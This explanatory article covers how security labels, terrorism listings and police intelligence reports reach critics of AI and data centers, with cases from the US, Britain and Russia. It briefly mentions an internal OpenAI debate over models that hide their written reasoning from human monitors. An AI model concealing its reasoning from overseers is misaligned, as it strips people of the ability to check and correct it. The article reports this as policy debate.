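# Security labels and retaliation against AI safety critics and whistleblowers

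## What security labels are and whom they reach

A security label is a government's description of a person, group or company as a terrorist, extremist, foreign agent or security risk, made without a criminal conviction. Governments use such labels to act early against people who may be planning violence or secretly working for another state. A label can lead to frozen money, a refused visa, exclusion from government contracts, or the loss of a job that requires access to secrets. Because officials can apply a label quickly and with little proof, they can also use it against people who merely disagree with them. By 2026 worry about this had spread to critics of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning anyone who publicly opposes or questions how companies and governments develop it.

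### Charges, labels and administrative measures

In a criminal case, prosecutors must name an offence that the law already defines, show the accused their evidence and convince a court beyond reasonable doubt before anyone is punished. Officials can impose administrative measures without a trial, such as a visa refusal, the loss of a security clearance or a ban on contracts, and a court may review them afterwards. Officials often use a security label to justify the measure that causes the harm, but either the label or the measure can occur without the other.

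Administrative measures in counter-terrorism have no generally accepted definition, according to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *Terrorism and human rights* (2024). The term usually covers coercive steps against people the authorities see as a national security risk, "irrespective of the laying of criminal charges". Courts can review most of these steps, but usually only after officials have imposed them and only if the affected person asks. Judges then apply a lower standard of proof, such as whether the claim is more likely true than not, and tend to defer to the authorities' assessment. Protections a defendant would have at trial, such as the rule against hearsay, may not apply.

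The two overlap. Legislatures have also extended criminal law to acts that come before an attack, so that in some countries travelling with a terrorist purpose is itself a crime. The European Court of Human Rights can treat a measure as punishment whatever the government calls it, depending on the measure's intent, character and severity. That seems right, since losing a nationality is harsher than many criminal sentences.

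### The critics

Some critics work inside the industry. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were safety researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until the company fired them in the autumn of 2026. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Another critic, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a public warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Ryan Greenblatt is an outside researcher who was then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking company secrets, which Greenblatt denies. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal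 article reprinted by Hindustan Times, covers all three cases.

Others have never worked in AI. In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate CodePink, a left-wing campaign group, and its allies for possible breaches of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), according to Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*. FARA is a 1938 law that requires agents of foreign principals to register. Police arrested Lux Claridge, a teacher in Emporia, Kansas, for clapping at a public meeting about a data center, as Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town drops charges against teacher arrested for clapping* recounts. A critic can also be a company. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from contracts on security grounds.

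Of these, only Anthropic received a security label in the strict sense. Cotton asked for an investigation, which is not a finding. Claridge faced ordinary criminal charges. At OpenAI, a private employer, the company's own security team examined the researchers' phones without government involvement. Coxon left by choice. US law-enforcement reports on "anti-tech violent extremism" come closer to a label for critics as a class. But most of the pressure on named individuals so far has come from employers and local police, and different rules govern each.

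### Retaliation, pretext and chilling effect

Retaliation is harm done to someone because of what they said or reported. A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear official consequences. Employees can similarly fall silent because they fear their employer.

The word "because" in the first definition is hard to apply. During the summer of 2026 Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning from human monitors. Korbak pressed for outside investigators to get more access. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, and within weeks the company opened a leak investigation. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing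 messages in some chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired all three. The firings were retaliation if OpenAI would have kept a less outspoken employee who did the same things, in which case the stated reason was at least partly a pretext. Otherwise they were discipline. Courts have a formal test for this question, but an outsider can rarely answer it from the public record.

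Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe another case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she flatly denies. They point out that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

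A chilling effect can occur without that kind of proof. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In an open letter quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the three researchers wrote that terminations like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They have a grievance, so their word should not settle the matter. But Sayidali and colleagues also cite a March report on sweeping confidentiality agreements by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress. Its investigators found that such agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, can have the same effect.

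### Five questions to ask of any such power

Powers as different as a terrorist listing and a cancelled visa become comparable once one asks the same things of each:

1. What is its stated purpose?
2. Who decides?
3. On what evidence?
4. What follows for the target?
5. How can the target challenge it?

The case of Shamima Begum, who left London as a schoolgirl for territory held by the Islamic State group, does not involve AI but shows how a security label can work in practice. The Home Secretary, a government minister, stripped her of her British citizenship in February 2019 on national security grounds. Secret evidence is not unusual in such proceedings. Begum could appeal, but in February 2021 the Supreme Court held that she could not return to Britain to do so. According to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, a special tribunal upheld the decision in February 2023 and the Court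 of Appeal agreed a year later, five years after Begum lost her citizenship.

### The case for acting early

Some opponents of AI have used or attempted violence. In 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of trying to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. They found kerosene and an anti-AI manifesto on him, according to tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*, a Croatian news article that draws partly on the Guardian. In Indianapolis unknown attackers shot at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, who found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials across the country. Emporia, where police arrested Claridge, moved its meetings online after its commissioners received death threats.

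Covert foreign influence exists too. OpenAI has reported that people linked to Chinese influence operations used its models to stoke fear about data centers. The Western Journal's *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt* reports that Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds the wider concern about Chinese influence on the opposition credible on that basis. OpenAI has an obvious interest in data centers, and no federal agency had verified the wider claim when that article appeared in June 2026. Still, it would be odd for a government to ignore such a report.

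A state can act before harm occurs. Criminal law already covers attempts, incitement and some preparation. Administrative measures are faster, can be used against foreigners whom no domestic court can try, and let the state act on intelligence that an agency cannot reveal without losing its source. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights accepts that, within strict limits, they can be useful in a crisis because police need not wait for a court's approval. In testimony published by Just Security, *How the Domestic Terrorist Label Endangers Rights and Drives Extremist Violence*, a former senior Justice Department official criticises terrorist labels for domestic groups. But she credits the listing of foreign terrorist organisations, and the crime of giving them material support, with helping to stop fighters from travelling to join the Islamic State group.

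How much these measures improve security is much less clear. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights found very few evaluations, and noted that the measures are certain to harm rights but not certain to improve security. Prosecutors can also charge arson and shootings without any label. The argument for labels is therefore strongest against targets a trial cannot reach, such as foreign organisations and hidden foreign money, and weakest against a local person who acted openly.

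### How a power stretches

A power meant for terrorists or spies can be used against critics without a change in the law. This usually begins with loose wording. In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including through public demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, infers that the warning is aimed at opponents of AI, though the department identified no particular protest. The word "goals" is broad enough to allow that reading. If China would gain from slower American construction, then on a literal reading anyone who opposes a data center furthers a Chinese goal, even if they have never spoken to a Chinese official.

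Loose wording matters more because a minister or an agency, not a judge, normally applies a security label. Sometimes it is the same agency that made the accusation. The evidence may stay secret, so the target has to rebut a case they haven't seen. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights gives examples, though none are about AI critics. Egypt put thousands of people, including human rights defenders and opposition politicians, on its terrorist list without court hearings. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Türkiye put many people on lists of wanted terrorism suspects, with no way to contest their listing.

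Private parties then add their own consequences. A bank may close the account of a labelled group, and an employer may drop an applicant whose name turns up in a search. Neither needs proof, because each is only avoiding risk, and a court that later cancels the label may have no power over those decisions. Relatives can suffer too, since the stigma marks whole families as supporters of terrorism. Late review makes the harm worse, because a group that clears its name in court after two years may already have lost its donors and staff.

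Measures meant to protect infrastructure can also be stretched to reach critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as it does dams, nuclear facilities and hospitals. His sources say the change would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics. These unnamed sources are predicting the effect of a designation that the groups are still seeking, so their claim is a warning more than a finding. It is plausible because the designation would make it easier for companies and federal police to exchange information about US citizens.

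### Telling misuse from proper use

The most useful question is whether the measure responds to conduct or to opinion. In Provo, Utah, a sheriff's deputy removed Aspen Azalea from a planning meeting on data centers in October 2026 and swore that he felt a knee or a kick to the groin. Thomas (2026), in *Utah County Planning Commission meeting disruption ends in protester's arrest*, reports that advocacy groups say their video shows excessive force against someone who was not speaking out at the time. The facts are disputed, but an assault on an officer would clearly count as conduct, whereas Claridge's clapping five times after a warning against it barely does.

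At the other end, House Republicans relied partly on work by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, when they asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centers. The institute treated a public panel on the dangers of AI as key evidence because two Chinese scholars took part. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* quotes its analysts as writing, "The fact that this panel happened at all is itself telling." But holding a discussion is speech, and sharing a view with Beijing doesn't single anybody out when 64 percent of Americans oppose rapid construction of AI data centers, according to an Ipsos poll cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026).

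When the conduct is minor, the evidence of retaliation comes mainly from comparing how officials treated people who broke the same rule without criticising anyone. Darren Blanchard, a farmer in Claremore, Oklahoma, spoke against a data center for 30 seconds longer than the rules allowed, and the city charged him with trespassing, an offence that carries a $200 penalty. He and his lawyers asked for the police video and for records of earlier disturbances at other public meetings, which would allow this comparison. The city quoted a fee of $17,125.44. The state attorney general's office told it to release the footage without that fee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oklahoma city tries to charge farmer arrested at data center debate $17,000*. In the OpenAI case, the same comparison would require knowing what happened to the other employees whom the investigators questioned, and to anyone else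 on the staff who used disappearing messages.

The three researchers lost their jobs soon after a period of internal argument about safety, and also soon after a leak. The timing is consistent with either explanation, so it does little to show which is right.

Statements by decision-makers can be more revealing, provided the speakers actually made the decision. Cotton conceded that Americans have "valid concerns" about data centers, which counts in his favour, but a senator can only ask for an investigation. President Trump heads the branch of government that would carry it out. According to Klippenstein, two days before the Justice Department's warning about foreign goals, Trump began a series of posts that cast opposition to AI as treasonous and traced it to China. Those posts do not prove that the department had AI's critics in mind, but they would be among the first evidence cited if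 it ever prosecuted one.

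## Terrorism listings and domestic terrorism orders

A terrorism listing is the harshest of the security labels because it can make it a crime to voice support for a group. In 2025, Britain used this power against a protest movement known mainly for damaging property. American officials can list foreign groups but have no statute for listing domestic ones, so President Trump has turned to investigators, banks and the tax authority instead. There is no public record of any government listing an AI safety or anti-AI group as terrorist or extremist. Governments have so far targeted critics of other things, but the rules are not limited to those subjects.

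### How Britain bans a group

Proscription, the British legal act of banning an organisation as terrorist, relies on a wide definition of terrorism. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as the use or threat of certain serious acts to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. These acts include serious violence against a person, serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system. Saboteurs who knocked out a data center to change AI policy could therefore count as terrorists in British law even if they hurt nobody.

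The Home Secretary may ban any organisation she believes to be "concerned in terrorism". The phrase covers groups that commit, prepare, promote or encourage terrorist acts. Under the published policy quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), she also considers factors such as the scale of the group's activities and the threat it poses to the UK, and bans it only if that is proportionate. Both Houses of Parliament must approve her order, although in an urgent case they can vote after it takes effect. Nobody has to warn the group or hear its side before the ban.

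Once the ban takes effect, anyone who belongs to the group or invites support for it faces up to 14 years in prison. The same maximum applies to anyone who expresses an opinion supportive of the group and is reckless about whether it will encourage others to support the group. Wearing or displaying something that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months. Separate offences cover funding the group or handling its money. Sharing the group's goals remains legal, so a campaigner may say that an arms factory should close, but not that they support the banned group trying to close it.

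A banned group, or anyone the ban affects, can ask the Home Secretary to lift it. If she refuses, they can appeal to the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence. The ban stays in force during this process. The People's Mujahedin, an Iranian opposition group, won its appeal in 2007 and came off the list in 2008, after seven years. Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the protest group Palestine Action, instead asked the High Court for judicial review, in which judges decide whether a minister acted lawfully.

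### Why ministers banned Palestine Action

Ammori and Richard Barnard founded Palestine Action in 2020 to stop British companies supplying Israel's military. The group mainly targeted Elbit Systems UK, a subsidiary of an Israeli arms company, but also targeted banks and other firms it connected with Elbit. Its activists carried out 385 actions in five years. Officials classed three of these as terrorism: raids on a Thales site in Glasgow in 2022, on the Elbit subsidiary Instro Precision in Kent in June 2024, and on an Elbit site near Bristol that August. During the Bristol raid, an activist hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026).

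In February 2025, the Home Secretary, then Yvette Cooper, asked a group of officials and police to consider banning Palestine Action. The government's terrorism analysts reported that the organisation met the legal test. Counter-terrorism police argued that charging individuals failed to deal with the network behind them, including its leaders and funding, and that a ban would let police break up the whole organisation. The Foreign Office found no significant foreign-policy reason for a ban. Officials told Cooper that they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property.

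Cooper had accepted the recommendation by mid-May but waited for more information. On 20 June activists broke into Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force base, and damaged two aircraft. She confirmed the ban the same day. The Court of Appeal later found that the break-in clearly affected the timing, whether or not it was itself terrorism. Parliament approved the order on 2 and 3 July, and the ban took effect on 5 July. Members of Parliament could not vote on Palestine Action alone, because the same order banned two violent far-right groups, the Maniacs Murder Cult and the Russian Imperial Movement. This made it very awkward to vote against the order, which is a reason to give less weight to Parliament's approval as a check.

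### The people with placards

Opponents of the ban began sitting in public places with signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action". Only the second sentence is an offence, as most of them knew. Ammori's lawyers counted over 2,000 arrests by October 2025. Amnesty International had counted more than 3,300 by June 2026, more than 2,000 of them for holding the signs, according to Common Dreams' *'Travesty of Justice'* (2026). HR NEWS's *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity* cites Home Office statistics of more than 3,600 arrests in the year to June. Defend Our Juries, the campaign group that organises the protests, put the total at around 4,200 by early November. These totals are of the same order of magnitude, though they cover different periods and perhaps different offences.

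In June 2026, over 700 cases were still waiting in the criminal courts of England and Wales, and many more of those arrested had not been charged. Before the ban, in June 2025, officials told Cooper that police had made 159 arrests since August 2024 in connection with the group's direct action. By Amnesty's count, police arrested about twenty times as many people for peaceful protest in the ban's first year.

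The judges gave little weight to the number of sign-holders, because those people had chosen to risk arrest. They gave more weight to people who stay away from lawful marches about Gaza for fear that police will mistake them for supporters of Palestine Action. The Court of Appeal accepted that this group was probably "significant in number" and that the ban directly caused them to stay away. Amnesty International's *UK* (2026), a response to the High Court ruling that February, described a severe chilling effect on lawful speech. The High Court itself had found a more limited effect, mainly on people who would support Palestine Action, and no widespread effect on support for the Palestinian cause.

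### Two courts, opposite answers

Three High Court judges ruled in February 2026 that the ban was unlawful. They held that Cooper had broken her own policy by counting the extra powers a ban gives the police, since every ban brings those powers and they cannot be a reason to choose one group over another. They also found the ban disproportionate because very few of the group's actions were terrorism, ordinary criminal law could deal with those, and they had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" to justify such a restriction on speech and assembly. The judges left the ban in force while the government appealed.

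In June five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed both findings. They read the policy as an open list of relevant factors, which left Cooper free to consider whether a ban would work. On proportionality they asked four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a basic right?
2. Does the ban have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it?
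4. Does the ban strike a fair balance between individual rights and the interests of the community?

The third and fourth questions were the hard ones. On the third, Ammori's lawyers said police could charge people with burglary, criminal damage or conspiracy. The Court of Appeal replied that prosecution usually follows the damage, and that jailing individuals would not necessarily stop an organisation built from secret cells. On the fourth, fair balance, the judges said the High Court had been wrong to look only at the three terrorist incidents, because a minister has to predict what a group will do next and its other activities are evidence of that. They pointed to the group's "Underground Manual", with instructions on how to form a cell, avoid detection and "disrupt, damage or destroy" a target. They also held that judges should give ministers wide latitude on national security.

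All three incidents have now led to convictions, which weakens the claim that existing law could not cope. A Scottish court jailed the Glasgow raiders, an English judge jailed four people over Bristol in June 2026, and a London jury found eight guilty over Kent on 3 December. But the Kent verdicts came almost two and a half years after the raid, which is the delay the government was worried about. Ordinary prosecution can also lead to a terrorism label. HR NEWS reports that the judge based the Bristol sentences on a "terrorist connection" that the jury had never considered.

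Ammori also compared her group's treatment with that of Just Stop Oil, Extinction Rebellion and an animal rights campaign that did about £1 million of damage, none of which the government had banned. The Court of Appeal replied that those groups were not comparable because officials had not assessed them as concerned in terrorism. This is a little circular, because the complaint was about how officials choose which groups to assess that way. The judges gave a better answer when they added that nothing in the evidence showed the other groups committing acts within the legal definition of terrorism.

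The judges conceded that Cooper's decision could have been "borderline", but held that this did not reduce the respect they owed it. This may be the most important part of the judgment for other movements, because if courts defer even in borderline cases, the minister in effect decides them. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, similarly complains that broad ministerial powers now accompany an already broad law. The public also cannot scrutinise part of the case, because the judges dealt with secret evidence in a closed judgment. Security-cleared lawyers argued about that evidence on Ammori's behalf.

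The Supreme Court agreed in July to hear her appeal on one of two proposed grounds but did not say which in its notice (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *UK anti-Israel group Palestine Action wins Supreme Court appeal bid*). At the hearing in early November, her lawyers argued that no earlier ban had rested solely on serious property damage. The government's lawyer replied that such damage can be terrorism without any violence against people, as the Act plainly provides. The justices had not ruled by 3 December 2026. Until they do, the Court of Appeal's judgment stands, the ban is lawful, and holding the sign is still a crime. Ammori has promised to go to the European Court of Human Rights if she loses.

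### What American officials can list

The US Secretary of State can designate a group as a foreign terrorist organization if it is foreign, threatens US nationals or national security, and either engages in terrorist activity or retains the capability and intent to do so. Anyone who then knowingly gives the group money, training or other material support faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The group has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision, and the government can show the judges classified evidence that it withholds from the group. Under a 2001 executive order, officials can also name a person or group a Specially Designated Global Terrorist, which freezes their property in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with them.

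The US has also labelled Palestine Action a terrorist group. Ynet's *US designates Palestine Action a global terrorist group, imposes sanctions* cites a Treasury notice of August 2026 that used the sanctions label. The Times of Israel calls the group a "foreign terrorist organization", a label that would also trigger the material-support crime. Ynet's account is safer to rely on because it is based on the notice itself. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration targets Palestine Action in far-left terror crackdown*, the listing followed a push by Secretary of State Marco Rubio to focus on "far-left terror", and Democrats worried that he was politicising counter-terrorism.

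No statute lets officials list a purely domestic group as a terrorist organization. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as crimes dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce the government, but the definition doesn't create a criminal offense or a list of groups. Prosecutors charge the underlying crimes, or use a different material-support law that covers help for specified violent crimes even if the people involved aren't on any list. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas used that law against two people they described as part of an antifa cell, after a shooting outside an immigration detention center wounded a police officer.

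The First Amendment is the main obstacle to an American version of proscription, because it protects people who only join a group or praise it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress punish Americans for training a listed foreign group, even in peaceful methods. But the justices noted that the law left people free to join such a group or speak in its favor independently. An American who held up the London placard on their own initiative would commit no crime.

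A foreign connection can expose a domestic group to sanctions. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity based in Texas, over alleged support for Hamas. In November 2025 the State Department listed four European groups that it linked to antifa. One of them, Italy's Informal Anarchist Federation, is probably the closest of any listed group to being anti-technology. In 2012 a cell acting in its name shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the leg. However, it is an anarchist network that has attacked many kinds of target, and the department's stated reasons did not include opposition to AI.

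### NSPM-7

Trump declared antifa a "domestic terrorist organization" by executive order on 22 September 2025, less than two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Antifa is a loose movement with no membership roll, and the label has no defined legal effect. On 25 September, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), titled *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. It instructs federal agencies and creates no new crimes. Its stated purpose is to let police "intervene in criminal conspiracies before they result in violent political acts".

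The memorandum puts a national strategy in the hands of the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which FBI agents work with local police and other agencies. Trump told them to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for political violence, and the funders, officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or aid it. They are also to investigate possible breaches of FARA by groups with foreign ties. He told the Attorney General to treat a range of politically motivated acts as domestic terrorism priorities, ranging from assault and destruction of property to trespass and "civil disorder".

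The financial instructions could do more harm to a lawful organisation than the policing instructions. The Treasury is to trace and disrupt the money behind political violence, and to guide banks on filing suspicious activity reports. A bank needs only a suspicion to file one and is not allowed to tell the customer. The Internal Revenue Service is to ensure that no tax-exempt body finances political violence, even indirectly, and to refer suspects to prosecutors. A charity could therefore lose its bank and its donors even if the government never labels it.

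Trump's memorandum also names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" as common threads in the violence, along with support for overthrowing the government. It adds "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality. Apart from violent overthrow, the First Amendment protects these opinions, and many peaceful people hold them. Trump's examples of violence are also one-sided. He cited the killings of Kirk and of a health insurance executive, but not the June 2025 murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic state legislator in Minnesota.

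Opposition to AI is not among the listed beliefs. But an eager investigator could consider someone anti-capitalist for saying that companies are risking lives for profit. Critics of data centers have already faced trespass charges under local law. In reports since then, US law enforcement has created a separate category for opponents of AI.

The administration can reasonably defend part of this, because political killings had become more frequent, police have to look for accomplices and funders, and the orders to investigate funders refer to aid for criminal conduct. Agents must still obey the Constitution, and FBI rules forbid an investigation based solely on protected speech. But that rule is a weak limit, because protected speech combined with a minor offence such as trespass can justify an investigation. An order limited to violent conduct would have served the same purpose without mentioning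 Christianity or capitalism.

Under NSPM-7, the Attorney General may recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations and must send their names to the president. In a memo of 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts may constitute domestic terrorism. No statute backs such a list, so it cannot make membership a crime. It can still guide investigations, and a group that does not know it is listed cannot appeal. In Britain, a banned group learns of its ban from a public order and knows which tribunal to approach.

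### The list of 1947

American officials have kept a list of domestic groups before. In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees and told Attorney General Tom Clark to name organisations that were "totalitarian, fascist, communist, or subversive" or that favoured political violence. Membership of a named group, or even "sympathetic association" with it, counted as evidence of disloyalty. Clark published the names that December without giving the groups notice, a hearing or reasons.

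The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations, which eventually named nearly 300 organisations, was meant to guide decisions about government jobs, but its use spread. The Treasury withdrew tax exemptions from listed groups, private employers consulted the list, and Congress later tried to keep members of listed groups out of public housing. None of this required a finding that a particular member had done anything wrong.

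Three listed groups sued, including the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, which raised money for refugees from the Spanish Civil War. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled for them five to three, though the five justices in the majority gave different reasons. The government had asked the courts to dismiss the cases at the outset, so the justices had to assume that the groups were as harmless as they claimed. Justice Harold Burton wrote that, on this assumption, the label was arbitrary and Truman's order did not authorise it. Justice Felix Frankfurter went further and relied on "the right to be heard before being condemned to suffer grievous loss". The dissenters replied that the list punished nobody, since it banned no activity and took no property.

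An official might now give a similar reply to defend a domestic terrorism list that no statute authorises, and *McGrath* is the best precedent against that defence. But the ruling did little to help the groups in practice. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without ordering the names off the list. The Justice Department introduced hearings in 1953, after most of the damage had happened, and the Refugee Committee dissolved two years later. President Nixon did not abolish the list until 1974. A secret list would be even harder to fight, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people cannot sue merely because the existence of government surveillance deters them from speaking.

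### Russia's extremism rulings

In Russia, prosecutors go to a judge before an organisation is labelled extremist. In June 2021 the Moscow City Court applied that label to three organisations linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny: his Anti-Corruption Foundation, a related foundation that defended citizens' rights, and his network of regional campaign offices. Prosecutors had accused them of destabilising society "under the guise of liberal slogans". The court heard the case in private because the state had classified the case file. Days earlier, President Putin had signed a law that barred people involved with extremist organisations from standing for parliament, including people who had left before the ruling.

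Criminal cases followed against people with increasingly distant ties to Navalny. A court sentenced Navalny to 19 years on extremism charges in August 2023, and he died in prison the next February. In January 2025 three of his lawyers received sentences of up to five and a half years for passing on his messages. That April four journalists received five and a half years each over their alleged work for his organisation. Prosecutors have also charged people who made small donations. In November 2023 the Supreme Court also banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no members or offices and was not represented at the hearing.

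Britain differs from Russia in that its judges ruled against the government once in the Palestine Action case and published their reasons, and British law leaves people free to argue for the group's aims. Even so, UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* reports that the UN Human Rights Committee criticised vague laws against "extremism", and that its vice-chair named developments in both countries among the reasons for its recommendations on freedom of association.

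The two definitions differ most on violence. A Russian court can find extremism in "inciting social discord", even without violence or the threat of it. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, criticised the lack of a violence requirement in 2012. Under this definition, a Russian prosecutor could seek to ban an AI safety group that only published reports and held marches. To ban the same group, a British Home Secretary would first have to believe that it was committing, preparing or encouraging acts such as serious violence or serious damage.

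## The "anti-technology extremism" category

Some American police analysts have begun to describe opposition to technology as a possible source of terrorism, though no government has put an AI safety group on a terrorist list. In reports that became public in 2026, the analysts used the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism". The phrase has no legal effect, but it influences what officers look for and write down. The reports cover violence as well as ordinary behaviour, such as photographing a building or complaining at a town hall.

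### What the reports contain

Daniel Boguslaw described the reports in WIRED on 26 May 2026. The magazine had obtained more than 1,000 unpublished pages from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Much of the later confusion comes from reading these pages as a single federal policy, although very different bodies wrote them.

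The new phrase comes from the New York Police Department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, its analysts speculated that a "chaotic atmosphere" caused by new AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The bureau also covered the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group that held extreme beliefs about AI and had links to several murders. The case is serious but doesn't fit the category well, because the dead include a Californian landlord and a Border Patrol agent rather than people who build AI.

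Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) reports that another fusion center, the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, listed "observation" and "photography" of AI data centers as suspicious activity. A fusion center in Western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminals and "environmental extremists" might attack such sites or use front companies to access American data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Most of the Pennsylvania warning is conventional, and one would expect someone in government to have written something like it.

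Monitoring meetings is harder to defend. Gizmodo reports that several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers. Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages*, a summary on a video-game news site, adds that the fusion centers monitored protests against data centers and the "Tesla Takedown" protests against Elon Musk's role in the US government.

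The Intercept separately obtained the best documented report. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent it to police agencies across the country in December 2025. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) quotes its main finding, that domestic violent extremists "are likely interested in targeting artificial intelligence (AI) data centers". The analysts conceded that they had no specific information about a plan to attack one in the Philadelphia area. Their evidence was mostly news reports and social media posts. The posts included one from an unnamed user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, others that alluded to a war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*, and a Facebook meme.

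The same analysts listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists, treating the exercise of a constitutional right as a warning sign. They also named three planned data centers as possible sites of future protests, which is useful for planning police shifts but is not evidence of terrorism.

### What the FBI did not do

Some websites exaggerated what these documents show. For example, da Costa's headline, *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*, is wrong. The phrase that caused the alarm came from New York police, and WIRED did not find it in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism. The FBI also could not have made criticism a form of terrorism by writing a report, because only Congress can change the statutory definition.

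The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who "commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity". This stock answer doesn't explain why residents' complaints about data centers ended up in intelligence files. But the passages quoted in these accounts don't show police charging anyone for criticising AI or adding a critic to a terrorist watchlist. They also don't show how often an analyst's report led an officer to act. A more accurate headline would have been that some police intelligence offices recorded lawful opposition to AI while looking for violence.

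In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, an interview with Hedges (2026), Boguslaw interprets the documents as the product of a security bureaucracy that has to manufacture new threat categories to sustain itself. Agencies do have an incentive to find new threats, since their budgets depend on them. But the quoted passages would look much the same if the analysts had just been cautious and a little lazy, and by the spring of 2026 they had good reason to be cautious.

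### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to the federal complaint, told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston. No one was injured in either incident. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a passage in which the writer says that if he is going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". Prosecutors say he also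 had a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

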